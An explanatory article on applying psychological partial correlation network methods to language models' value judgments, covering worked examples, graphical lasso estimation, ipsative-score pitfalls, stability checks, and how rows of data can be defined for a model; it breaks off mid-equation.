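# Can Partial Correlation Networks Reveal the Structure of Values and Traits in Language Models?

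## What is a partial correlation network, and why draw one of a model's values?

A partial correlation network is a diagram of the statistical relations among a set of variables. Each variable is a dot, or node, and a line, or edge, between two nodes means that the two variables remain correlated after adjusting for all the others. For more than a decade, psychologists have drawn such networks of symptoms, personality traits, attitudes and values, mostly from questionnaires. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer questionnaires, so researchers can draw the same kind of diagram from a model's answers. For example, *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) includes networks of language models' ratings of how vivid an imagined scene is.

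Values are an obvious next subject because developers try to shape them. A company that trains a model to be more honest might want to know whether the model's caution or loyalty to users changes as well. One way to start is to collect value judgments, meaning ratings, choices or written answers that a researcher can score for a value such as honesty. The developer then needs to know how the scores vary together from one row of data to the next, which average scores don't show. A model might average 4.2 out of 5 for honesty and 3.9 for caution whether its most honest answers were its most cautious or its least cautious. In a survey of people, a row is usually a person. For a language model, it could be a repeated run, a character that the model plays, or a different model, and the choice affects what the network means.

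A value with a relatively low average rating can still be well connected in a network. Zelli, Chirico and colleagues (2026), in *(Re-thinking) values and virtues*, asked 833 European athletes about their personal values and about the official values of sport in the World Anti-Doping Code. The athletes put excellence in performance among the least important of the sport values, but it was one of the best-connected nodes in the network.

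### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher scores a large set of a model's answers for honesty (H), transparency about its reasons (T) and accountability for its mistakes (A), and computes the correlation between each pair. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means there is no straight-line relation. Honesty and transparency correlate at 0.70, transparency and accountability at 0.60, and honesty and accountability at 0.42.

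All three values seem to hang together. But honesty and accountability might correlate only because each goes with transparency. To check, the researcher predicts honesty from transparency with a straight line and keeps the errors, that is, the part of honesty that transparency does not account for. The researcher does the same for accountability. The correlation between the two sets of errors is the partial correlation of honesty and accountability, controlling for transparency. With three variables there is a shortcut:

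$$r_{HA\cdot T}=\frac{r_{HA}-r_{HT}\,r_{TA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HT}^2)(1-r_{TA}^2)}}=\frac{0.42-0.70\times0.60}{\sqrt{0.51\times0.64}}=0$$

The product 0.70 × 0.60 is the correlation to expect between honesty and accountability if transparency were their only link. It comes to exactly 0.42, so nothing is left over. The same formula, with the letters swapped, gives the other two values:

$$r_{HT\cdot A}=\frac{0.70-0.42\times0.60}{\sqrt{(1-0.42^2)(1-0.60^2)}}\approx0.62$$

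$$r_{TA\cdot H}=\frac{0.60-0.70\times0.42}{\sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.42^2)}}\approx0.47$$

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and transparency | 0.70 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Transparency and accountability | 0.60 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Honesty and accountability | 0.42 | 0 | No |

The network therefore has three nodes and two edges, and each edge has its partial correlation as a weight:

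**Honesty** —— 0.62 —— **Transparency** —— 0.47 —— **Accountability**

The missing edge stands for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Here, once an answer's transparency is known, its accountability score doesn't help predict its honesty. Strictly, a zero partial correlation guarantees this only when the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. With other data, it rules out only a straight-line relation. The statistical model in which missing edges represent conditional independence is the Gaussian graphical model.

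Larger networks need a matrix. The researcher puts all the variances and covariances into a table, Σ, and inverts it to get the precision matrix, K. For the three invented values, with the scores standardised so that covariances and correlations are the same thing, the result is:

$$\Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.70&0.42\\0.70&1&0.60\\0.42&0.60&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad K=\Sigma^{-1}\approx\begin{bmatrix}1.96&-1.37&0\\-1.37&2.52&-0.94\\0&-0.94&1.56\end{bmatrix}$$

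Every entry of Σ is positive, yet K has a zero where honesty meets accountability. To turn an entry of K into a partial correlation, one divides it by the square roots of the two matching diagonal entries and reverses the sign:

$$\text{partial correlation of } i \text{ and } j=-\frac{\kappa_{ij}}{\sqrt{\kappa_{ii}\,\kappa_{jj}}}$$

For honesty and transparency that is 1.37 / √(1.96 × 2.52), or 0.62 again. Partial correlations can also be derived from regression. Epskamp and Fried (2016) explain in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* that a partial correlation is proportional to the slope for one variable in a regression that predicts the other from everything else in the set. The edges at a node therefore show which variables would have nonzero weights in a regression predicting it. In the example, a regression of honesty on the other two values gives transparency a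 weight of 0.70 and accountability a weight of zero.

In real data, sampling error leaves a small nonzero estimate even where the true partial correlation is zero, so researchers usually add a penalty that sets weak edges to zero.

An edge also depends on which other variables are in the set. If the researcher had left out transparency, the edge between honesty and accountability would have been 0.42. Letina, Blanken and colleagues (2019) note in *Expanding Network Analysis Tools in Psychological Networks* that partial correlations are usually smaller than plain ones. But controlling for a variable can create an edge as well as remove one, so an edge is not just the ordinary correlation with some noise taken out. If honesty and accountability did not correlate at all, and each correlated at 0.60 with transparency, their partial correlation would be about −0.56. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom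 (2016) point out in *Generalized Network Psychometrics* that this can happen when two unrelated variables have a common effect in the set.

### From symptoms to values

The standard illustration in psychology has the same structure as the honesty example. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical survey in which fatigue correlates at 0.31 with insomnia and at −0.26 with the ability to concentrate. Insomnia and concentration correlate weakly, at −0.08. That correlation disappears when fatigue is held constant, so the network connects insomnia and concentration only through fatigue.

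The example concerns symptoms because the network approach started as an argument about what mental disorders are. Medicine often explains symptoms by a common cause. A lung tumour, for example, makes a patient cough up blood, feel chest pain and run short of breath, and all three fade if a doctor removes it. Psychologists have long treated traits and disorders similarly, as latent variables, which are unmeasured causes that several measured variables share. In *Network analysis* (2013), Borsboom and Cramer propose instead that symptoms cause one another, so no separate disease has to explain them. For example, worry leads to insomnia, and insomnia leads to fatigue. Symptoms can also form a feedback loop, as in a case from Borsboom's *A network theory of mental disorders* (2017). Someone who believes that others can read their mind becomes suspicious and avoids people, and the isolation then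 keeps the belief from being corrected.

*The network approach to psychopathology* (Robinaugh, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2019) dates the idea to 2008 and reviews 363 articles from its first decade. Researchers soon applied it outside psychiatry too. *State of the aRt personality research* (Costantini, Epskamp and colleagues, 2015) shows how to draw networks from a common personality questionnaire, and *Network analysis of multivariate data in psychological science* (Borsboom, Deserno and colleagues, 2021) uses political attitudes as one of its main examples. General intelligence also has a network explanation, in which separate mental abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop.

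Epskamp and Fried say that researchers can use a partial correlation network without believing that its items act on each other. They describe it as a tool for exploring data that may even help to reveal a latent variable, since items with a hidden common cause tend to form a tightly connected cluster. A researcher can therefore draw a network of a language model's value judgments while doubting that honesty and transparency act on each other inside the model.

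Before researchers used networks to study human values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had identified ten basic values (power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security) and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and conformity, conflict.

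In *Values in psychological network systems compared across groups*, Stanciu (2024) drew networks of these values from two German surveys, adding life satisfaction as a further node. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rated how similar they were to each. In the World Values Survey, which had ten value items and 2,046 respondents, the strongest edge was a negative one between security and adventure (−0.31), as expected from the circle. There were positive edges between security and following rules (0.28) and between being rich and having success (0.27). But the network did not fit the circle perfectly. Benevolence had a small positive edge with success (0.11), though they are on opposite sides of the circle, and ten of the sixteen sizeable edges crossed the boundaries between Schwartz's broader groups of values. Life satisfaction was barely connected to any of the values.

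The second survey, the European Social Survey, had 21 value items and 2,947 respondents. Its edge between safety and adventure was only −0.18. With twice as many items, each edge controls for more variables, which may explain some of the difference, but the people and questions also differed. Comparing edge weights between a human network and a language model's network poses the same difficulty unless both use the same items.

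Letina and colleagues built a network of 26 psychological attributes, including some of Schwartz's values, from data on more than a million people. Most nodes from the same questionnaire clustered together. Some of that clustering surely reflects real similarity, but another reason for caution is that shared format and wording could produce the same clusters.

### Three claims a network might support

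Stanciu's paper also shows how easily a statistical description turns into a causal one. It says of partial correlations that causality "cannot be inferred in this way". A page later, it defines a node with high strength, the sum of the absolute values of its edge weights, as one with "a strong direct impact on other variables". It helps to separate three claims that someone might make with a partial correlation network.

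The most modest claim is that the network summarises the data. The 21 value items of the European Social Survey make 210 pairs, and Stanciu found 29 edges among them that were both statistically reliable and at least 0.10 in size. A reader can take in 29 lines much more easily than 210 correlations. Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues hold that one can always read such a network as showing which variables predict which, without making any causal claim. This reading requires little more than accurate estimates. For a language model, it would mean that transparency scores help to predict honesty scores in the model's answers to these particular questions.

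A stronger claim is that the network describes how the model's judgments are organised. For that to be true, the pattern would have to hold across different questionnaires, prompts and ways of choosing the rows. Even for people, Borsboom and colleagues warn that a network from a single survey of many people describes differences between them, which need not match the processes inside any one person. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 language models and found response tendencies that ran across the questionnaires, such as how readily a model agrees with statements about feelings and bodily experiences. Such a tendency could link two traits in a network even if the model handled each independently of the other.

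The developer who wants to know how honesty training will affect caution needs the strongest claim, that the network predicts the effect of an intervention. Borsboom defines two symptoms as causally connected if changing the state of one would change the probabilities for the other. A partial correlation network does not establish such a connection by itself. In the invented network, honesty might promote transparency, which in turn promotes accountability, so training for honesty should raise all three. Or transparency might promote both of the others, so training that acts on honesty alone would leave transparency and accountability unchanged. Both arrangements can produce exactly the correlations in the table, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.42, and therefore the same two edges. To find out which is right, the developer would have to change the model's honesty and measure the other two values again.

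## How is such a network estimated?

In the invented example, the correlations between honesty, transparency and accountability were exact, so the partial correlation for the missing edge was exactly zero. With real answers, the correlations have to be estimated. The researcher starts from a table with one row per respondent, however respondents are defined, and one column per value. The researcher then usually calculates the correlations between the values, converts them to partial correlations, removes the weak ones, summarises the resulting network and checks its accuracy. Free packages for the statistical language R can do all of this in a few lines of code, but the researcher still has several choices to make, and a bad early choice can invalidate the later steps.

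### Choosing a correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks, so it measures only whether one tends to rise with the other. The polychoric correlation suits answers on a short scale, such as 1 to 5. It treats each answer as a coarse record of a hidden, normally distributed score, with four thresholds dividing the range of hidden scores into the five answers. The polychoric correlation is the estimated correlation between two of these hidden scores. Epskamp and Fried describe it as the standard input for symptom networks. The R function they recommend automatically computes polychoric correlations for variables with up to seven different whole-number values, which it treats as ordinal.

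This method can give badly wrong estimates when a language model gives almost the same answer every time. It uses a table of how often each pair of answers occurs together, and its estimates are biased when the expected count in a cell is below about ten. Suppose a model rates honesty 5 out of 5 in 190 of 200 runs, and caution 5 out of 5 in 180. If the two ratings are unrelated, both should fall below 5 in only one run (200 × 0.05 × 0.10). Whether the actual count is zero, one or three is mostly luck, but it has a large effect on the correlation. If the model rates honesty 5 in every run, no type of correlation can be computed, because the honesty rating doesn't vary.

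The software also estimates each polychoric correlation from its own pair of columns, so the correlations may contradict one another. For example, honesty could nearly always rise with transparency, and transparency with accountability, while honesty and accountability move in opposite directions, which is impossible in a real set of scores. The R function warns the user and substitutes the nearest possible matrix, but Epskamp and Fried caution that the resulting network can still be very unstable. Typical signs are hardly any missing edges and partial correlations close to 1 or −1. They advise researchers to draw the network again from Spearman correlations and to distrust the polychoric version if the two look very different.

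In simulations mentioned in *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy* (Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried, 2016), both Spearman and Pearson correlations of ordinal answers produced too many false findings that one node was more central than another. If a model's answers barely vary, writing questions that draw out more variation is probably better than looking for a more sophisticated correlation method.

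### Rankings and centred scores

Some questionnaires make respondents rank values or choose between them, so that nobody can agree with everything. Researchers who use ordinary ratings often centre them instead, subtracting each respondent's average from that respondent's scores to remove differences in how highly respondents rate everything. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural value alignment, centres scores on Schwartz's ten values in this way. Centring makes sense for comparing which values different respondents put first, but it causes serious problems in a partial correlation network.

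After centring, every respondent's scores add up to zero. Full rankings also add up to the same total for everyone. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Since the total never varies, its variance is zero, and the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. For $p$ values with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average covariance $\bar{c}$, this gives:

$$0=p\,\sigma^2+p(p-1)\,\bar{c}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{average correlation}=\frac{\bar{c}}{\sigma^2}=-\frac{1}{p-1}$$

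The average correlation is therefore −0.11 for ten values and −0.50 for three, however the values are really related. Centring the scores in the invented example has a drastic effect:

| Pair | Correlation before centring | Correlation after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and transparency | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| Transparency and accountability | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| Honesty and accountability | 0.42 | −0.73 |

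(The average is −0.49 and not exactly −0.50 because the centred scores have slightly different variances.)

The same thing happens in real data. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* reports covariances between six vocational interests, measured once by ranking and once with a new scale that avoids the constraint. To two decimal places, every covariance between different interests was zero or negative with the ranking and zero or positive with the new scale.

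Ipsative scores also make it impossible to invert the matrix, because each score is completely determined by the others, as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) explain in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*. Once one knows eight of a respondent's ten centred scores, the remaining two must add up to a fixed number. If one is higher, the other is lower by the same amount, so every pair of values has a partial correlation of −1. A researcher may get no warning of this, since the penalised method described below can produce a network even from a matrix that has no inverse. Leaving out one value makes the matrix invertible again, but it doesn't restore the original correlations. In the example, honesty and transparency would still have a correlation of −0.25 if accountability were left out.

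The problem is worse when some answers barely vary. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, invented scores for ten students on four attributes, giving every student the same score on one of them. He put the attributes on a common scale and then adjusted each student's scores to add up to 100. The constant attribute now varied the most, with a standard deviation of 7.29, compared with 3.65 for the next highest. Likewise, if a model always rated honesty 5, its honesty ratings would vary after centring, but only because its ratings of other values varied.

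The amount of distortion depends on the questionnaire. With 30 scales, for example, the average correlation built in by the scoring is only −0.03. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples, found that forced-choice scores correlated less with one another than ordinary ratings of the same traits did, by amounts that varied considerably. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recommend a statistical model that treats each choice as a comparison between two hidden preferences, which produces scores that need not add up to a fixed total. For ordinary ratings, the simple solution is not to centre them. The network will then include any general tendency to give high ratings, which is also a problem, but one that the researcher can model.

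### From correlations to edges

The next step is to invert the correlation matrix and rescale its entries, as in the invented example. In a real sample, the correlation between honesty and accountability might be 0.45 instead of 0.42. The partial correlation would then be 0.05, and the network would gain a false edge. An error of 0.03 is common with 200 rows, where the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.06. False edges can appear in many more places in larger networks, since ten values make 45 pairs and 50 values make 1,225.

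The usual remedy is the graphical lasso. It looks for the precision matrix $K$ that maximises this expression:

$$\log\det(K)-\operatorname{trace}(SK)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}|\kappa_{ij}|$$

$S$ is the covariance or correlation matrix computed from the data. The first two terms measure how well $K$ fits the data, and without the third term the best $K$ would be the inverse of $S$. The third term penalizes the absolute size of the entries that become edges, which pulls them all towards zero and sets some to exactly zero. $\lambda$ controls the strength of this penalty. The software typically estimates a network for each of 100 values of $\lambda$, the largest of which removes every edge, so the networks range from empty to dense.

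To choose among them, it computes the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC) for each network and keeps the one with the lowest value:

$$\text{EBIC}=-2L+E\log N+4\gamma E\log P$$

Here $L$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, $E$ is the number of edges, $N$ the number of rows and $P$ the number of nodes. The researcher sets $\gamma$ (gamma), usually between 0 and 0.5. With 500 rows and ten values, each edge adds 6.2 points to the criterion if $\gamma$ is 0 and 10.8 points if it is 0.5. An edge is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that. Ignoring the shrinkage, an edge must have a partial correlation stronger than roughly 0.11 when $\gamma$ is 0 and 0.15 when it is 0.5.

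Using the graphical lasso with this criterion is called EBICglasso, and the most common R package sets $\gamma$ to 0.5 by default. Epskamp and Fried call the choice of $\gamma$ "somewhat arbitrary". A lower value finds more of the true edges but also more false ones. Epskamp and Fried tried three values on the answers of 221 people about 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The network had 105 edges with $\gamma$ at 0, 95 at 0.25 and 87 at 0.5. The number of people had a much larger effect. With only 50 of the 221 people and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the network had no edges.

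So a missing edge is not evidence that two values are unconnected. The method also works best if the true network is sparse, meaning that most pairs of variables have no edge, and this may be a poor assumption for values. Epskamp and colleagues point out in *Generalized Network Psychometrics* that if a latent variable causes the answers, the network should generally have no missing edges. For example, if one hidden cause makes every pair among ten ratings correlate at 0.49, all 45 partial correlations are about 0.10. The lasso may well delete many of these small edges and produce a sparse network, even though the true network has every edge.

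### Centrality and communities

Once the edges have weights, software can draw the network. It usually places connected nodes near each other, but their exact positions mean little. Epskamp and Fried warn that a difference of 0.01 in one edge weight can change the whole layout, so a researcher comparing two networks by eye should put the nodes in the same positions in both.

Researchers therefore use numbers to describe how well connected a node is. The most common is strength. Expected influence also adds up the weights of a node's edges, but with the signs left in. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$:

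$$\text{strength}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}|w_{ij}|\qquad\qquad\text{expected influence}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}$$

In the invented network, transparency has a strength of 0.62 + 0.47 = 1.09, honesty 0.62 and accountability 0.47. Each node's expected influence equals its strength because there are no negative edges. The two measures can differ greatly for values that conflict. In Stanciu's network from the World Values Survey, security's edges to adventure (−0.31) and to following rules (0.28) contribute 0.59 to its strength but −0.03 to its expected influence. Expected influence also depends on the direction of scoring. If a researcher scored recklessness instead of caution, that node's edges and expected influence would change sign, but its strength would stay the same.

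Two other measures reflect indirect connections. Closeness is high if a node is a short distance from all the others, and betweenness is high if it often lies on the shortest path between two others. Different measures can rank nodes differently. In the network of 26 psychological attributes by Letina and colleagues, tradition had the highest strength, but on the measures that reflect indirect connections, empathy came first and tradition fourth.

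Researchers also look for communities, which are groups of nodes more strongly connected to one another than to the rest. In *Exploratory graph analysis*, Golino and Epskamp (2017) propose treating each community as one dimension of the data, much as a psychologist might sort questionnaire items into a few traits. Their procedure estimates a network with EBICglasso and then applies an algorithm called walktrap, which is based on random walks from node to node that follow strong edges more often than weak ones. Short walks tend to stay within a densely connected group. As *An Experimental Study of Dimension Reduction Methods on Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, the algorithm merges nodes step by step based on these walks and uses a measure called modularity to choose how many groups to keep.

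Golino and Epskamp tested the procedure on 32,000 simulated data sets, each with two or four latent factors. It did about as well as several established methods in many conditions. When four factors correlated at 0.7, it was the only method that could identify them, and with 5,000 rows it was right every time. But latent factors generated all the data, so the test shows only that the procedure can count factors when they exist. The test can't show that a community in a new network comes from a latent factor rather than from values that affect one another.

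Conflicting values are also difficult to handle because they can produce negative edges, and the probability of a step in a random walk can't be negative. If the researcher drops the minus signs, opposites such as security and adventure can end up in the same community. The stability of the communities is also worth checking. *Identifying key psychological characteristics among Chinese individuals with eating disorders* repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled data sets and used a stability threshold of 0.70 for the placement of each item.

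### Measuring the uncertainty

An estimated network can look convincing and still lead to false conclusions about which nodes matter. In their paper on accuracy, Epskamp and colleagues simulated 500 respondents from a network of eight nodes in a ring, each connected equally strongly to its two neighbours. The network they estimated from these data closely resembled the original, but some nodes appeared more central than others, although all eight were equally central by design.

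Epskamp and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in the edge weights. The software draws rows at random from the data, with replacement, to make a new table of the original size, then estimates the network again. It repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the estimates for an edge form its bootstrapped interval. With the lasso, this interval shows how precise an edge weight is. They advise against using it to test whether the edge is zero, because the penalty already determines which edges are kept.

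They applied this to 359 women with full or partial post-traumatic stress disorder, who had rated 17 symptoms. The network had 78 of 136 possible edges. Most intervals were wide, so a ranking of all 78 edges by weight would have been mostly noise. Only three edges were clearly stronger than the rest, including the one between being jumpy and being over-alert.

Bootstrapped intervals don't work for centrality, because the resampled values are biased. Epskamp and colleagues instead drop a random share of the rows, re-estimate the network and correlate the new centralities with the original ones. The correlation stability (CS) coefficient is the largest share of rows one can drop and still have a 95% chance of a correlation of at least 0.7. It was 0.44 for strength and only 0.05 for closeness and betweenness in the study of the 359 women, and 0.08 for strength in the ring of equal nodes.

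By convention, researchers should interpret differences in centrality only if the CS coefficient is at least 0.25, and preferably above 0.5. These thresholds come from a simulation with 24,000 data sets. When all the nodes were equally central, roughly three quarters of the coefficients were below 0.25 and most of the rest were below 0.5. Epskamp and colleagues call the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and say that researchers should not treat them as definite. A low coefficient can mean that there are too few rows or that the nodes hardly differ in centrality, and more data will help only in the first case.

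All these checks treat the rows as independent. A researcher can easily get 10,000 answers from a language model by repeating the same few prompts, and the intervals will then be very narrow. The intervals show how precisely the researcher has measured the model's answers to those prompts, but other prompts might give a different network.

### Alternatives to the lasso

The lasso is most useful when there are many variables and few rows. With many rows, a researcher can compute ordinary partial correlations and keep those that pass a significance test. Letina and colleagues did this with a method by Williams and Rast. They had more than a million respondents and wanted to detect weak edges, which the lasso tends to remove. At a significance level of 0.001, they kept 144 of 325 possible edges.

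But with so many rows, almost every edge is significant. With the full sample, a partial correlation of about 0.003 would have passed Letina and colleagues' test, so they told the software that they had only 4,131 respondents, the median number who had completed both questionnaires in a pair. This raised the threshold to about 0.05. A researcher who can generate unlimited rows from a language model can make any nonzero edge significant, so a minimum edge size chosen in advance would be more informative than a significance test alone.

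When an edge is missing, neither the lasso nor a significance test shows whether the true partial correlation is zero or the data are too noisy to tell. Bayesian estimation can distinguish the two. The researcher gives each edge a prior probability of being present, then updates it with the data. Suppose the prior probability is 20%. If the data are ten times as likely without the edge as with it, the probability falls to about 2%, which is evidence that the edge is absent. If the data are equally likely either way, the probability stays at 20%, which shows that the data were uninformative. This is a considerable advantage for a developer who wants to claim that honesty and caution are unconnected in a model's answers.

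The drawback is that the prior can dominate the result. Vogels and colleagues (2024) compared Bayesian methods and the graphical lasso on simulated data, and one Bayesian package, BGGM, did badly. With ten nodes and 20 rows, it gave absent edges an average probability of 0.88. Mulder (2026), in *Comment on Vogels et al. (2024)*, traces this to the prior. Vogels and colleagues had run BGGM with a prior probability of two thirds for each edge, against 0.2 for the other Bayesian methods, while at most 10% of the possible edges were present. Mulder, who helped to develop BGGM, repeated the simulation with a prior of 0.2, and the average for absent edges fell to 0.15. But the average for present edges also fell, from 0.90 to 0.30, because 20 rows gave the package too little data to move the estimates far from the prior.

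The comparison also shows that the choice of method made little difference for the small random networks and more for the large ones. One measure is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen absent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten nodes and 350 rows, the graphical lasso scored 0.94 and the Bayesian methods scored between 0.91 and 0.95. With 100 nodes, 700 rows and 10% of the possible edges present, the lasso scored 0.78 and the Bayesian methods scored between 0.80 and 0.92.

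A network of Schwartz's ten values is closer to the first case, so the choice of method may matter less than near-constant answers or centred scores. However, the simulated data were normally distributed, unlike answers on a five-point scale, and the true networks were very sparse. Epskamp and Fried's default network of stress symptoms had 46% of its possible edges, and that of Letina and colleagues had 44%. If networks of a language model's values are equally dense, a different method could be best.

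## Who are the respondents when the subject is a language model?

A correlation can only be computed from rows of data that differ. In a survey, each row holds one person's answers. Some people rate honesty higher than others do, and the researcher checks whether the same people also rate caution higher. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, that psychological tests measure differences between individuals, and that a score has meaning only within a distribution of scores. A single language model has no such distribution, so the researcher has to create one. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that language models are neither single participants nor populations of independently varying individuals, so statistical methods made for either case may not apply.

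### What can fill the rows

At least five kinds of row are possible, and each gives a different meaning to an edge between honesty and caution.

| Each row is | What differs between rows | What a positive edge would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated run of one prompt | Chance | The more honest answers to this prompt tend to be more cautious |
| A context | The situation put to one model | Situations that bring out the model's honesty also bring out its caution |
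| A persona prompt | The character one model plays | The more honest characters tend to be more cautious |
| A fine-tuned variant | The extra training one model receives | Training that raises honesty tends to raise caution |
| A different model | Almost everything | The more honest products tend to be more cautious |

Repeated runs of one model are the easiest respondents to collect. A language model samples each word partly at random, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature, so one prompt can produce different answers. But if each question goes into a fresh conversation, the honesty rating in run 7 is no more related to the caution rating in run 7 than to the one in run 12. The true correlation is therefore zero, and any edge in the network is false. If the whole questionnaire goes into one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing.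 Lin points out that consistency between answers may then be a property of the conversation rather than evidence of an underlying trait.

Runs are more informative when the model writes a long answer that the researcher scores for several values, but the network still describes only the answers to one prompt. The 2026 tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same point about reliability, explaining that agreement between runs generalises only to that prompt and model.

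When each row is a context, the rows still belong to one model, but they differ because the situations differ. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options, one more secular or emancipative than the other. Averaged over all the models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.57 when the model acted as someone's agent and 0.80 when it judged another person's behaviour. It was 0.55 in scenarios about science and 0.76 in scenarios about the family. A within-model network needs shifts like these, and it needs many contexts, each with a score for every value. GYROval has one scenario for each combination of seven themes, four roles and eight facets of value. A network of the eight facets within one model would therefore have only 28 rows, one for each combination of theme and role, and some of the variation would come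 from the wording of individual scenarios.

Persona prompts can supply thousands of rows of data. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compares correlations among personas with those among people for 16 pairs of psychological measures. Gemini 3.5 Flash's personas preserved 13 of the 16 human correlations, Claude Sonnet 5's preserved 11 and DeepSeek V4-Pro's preserved 10. Some of the exceptions were large. Two tests of reflective thinking correlated at 0.36 in people but at 0.88 or more in the three sets of personas whose scores varied on both tests.

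A persona network describes the characters a model can play, which may be stereotypes. It also depends on which characters the researcher writes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that populations of personas have scores that mirror the personalities used to create them. If most of the honest characters are also cautious, the network will probably connect honesty and caution.

Fine-tuned variants are copies of one model, each given different extra training. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) describes variants trained on texts from different domains, which ended up with different personality scores. If each row holds a variant's change from the original model, a network estimated from these rows shows which values change together in training. The researcher's choice of texts affects this network too, since a collection of honest texts may also happen to be cautious. Each row requires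 a separate training run.

Treating each model as one respondent is most like a human survey. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), repeated runs of the same model differed far less than different models did, so chance can't explain most of the differences between models. But response bias might explain most of them, according to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026).

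Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Two of the 20 models in GYROval, Yandex's Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, made identical choices in all 214 scenarios where both gave usable answers, so Didenko and colleagues count only 19 distinct systems. But models from the same developer don't always answer similarly. Plisiecki and colleagues studied 50 models and found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. Scores on this dimension ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

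Even 50 models are a small sample for estimating a network. With ten values as nodes, the standard error of a partial correlation near zero is about 0.16. With all 45 questionnaires in that study as nodes, it would be about 0.5, which is larger than almost any edge one would expect.

### Between models and within a model

Differences between models and differences between contexts can lead to opposite conclusions. Psychologists have long debated the same problem in people. Molenaar, in *On the necessity to use person-specific data analysis approaches in psychology*, offers a mathematical proof that studies of human development should analyse variation within individuals instead of differences between them. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that results about a population apply to individuals only under strict conditions, known as ergodicity.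 The same statistical structure must hold for every person, and each person's averages and variances must stay constant over time.

Typing is a simple case in which these conditions fail. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, explain that faster typists make fewer mistakes because they have more experience, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. The correlation between speed and mistakes is therefore negative between people and positive within each person.

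To see how common such differences are, Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six data sets with many measurements of each person over time. In one, 78 people, just over half of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Correlations were stronger between people than within the average person: 0.75 versus 0.47 for depressed mood and loss of pleasure, 0.71 versus 0.40 for depressed mood and worry, and 0.46 versus 0.23 for fear and avoidance. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, which summarises the study, notes that fear and avoidance were negatively correlated in a few people.

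In four of the nine comparisons that Fisher and colleagues made, the average correlations between and within people agreed. Correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as from group to group, partly because the groups were the same people at different moments, so the group correlations could hardly vary much. Still, a correlation in a group may be a poor guide to any particular member, even when it matches the average member.

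Borsboom and Haslbeck are more hopeful in *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. They argue that a formal theory can connect the two levels by predicting which patterns should appear within people and which between them. Without such a theory, a researcher can't infer the network at one level from the network at the other.

An example with invented numbers shows what could go wrong with language models. A researcher scores three models for honesty and caution in three contexts. Each cell gives honesty first and caution second:

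| Model | Medical question | Dispute at work | Code review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 2.5 | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| B | 2.5, 3.5 | 3.0, 3.0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| C | 3.5, 4.5 | 4.0, 4.0 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4.0, 4.0 |

Honesty and caution have a correlation of 1 across the three models' averages, but −1 across the contexts within each model. Real correlations would be weaker, but their signs could differ in the same way. A customer comparing these products would be right to expect the more honest model to be more cautious, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that any of the three models is most cautious in its most honest answers.

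Putting all nine rows into one analysis mixes the two relations. The total covariance is the sum of the covariance between models and the covariance within them, and the same is true of the variances:

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\text{cov}_{\text{between}}+\text{cov}_{\text{within}}}{\text{var}_{\text{between}}+\text{var}_{\text{within}}}=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{6}}{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{6}}=0.6$$

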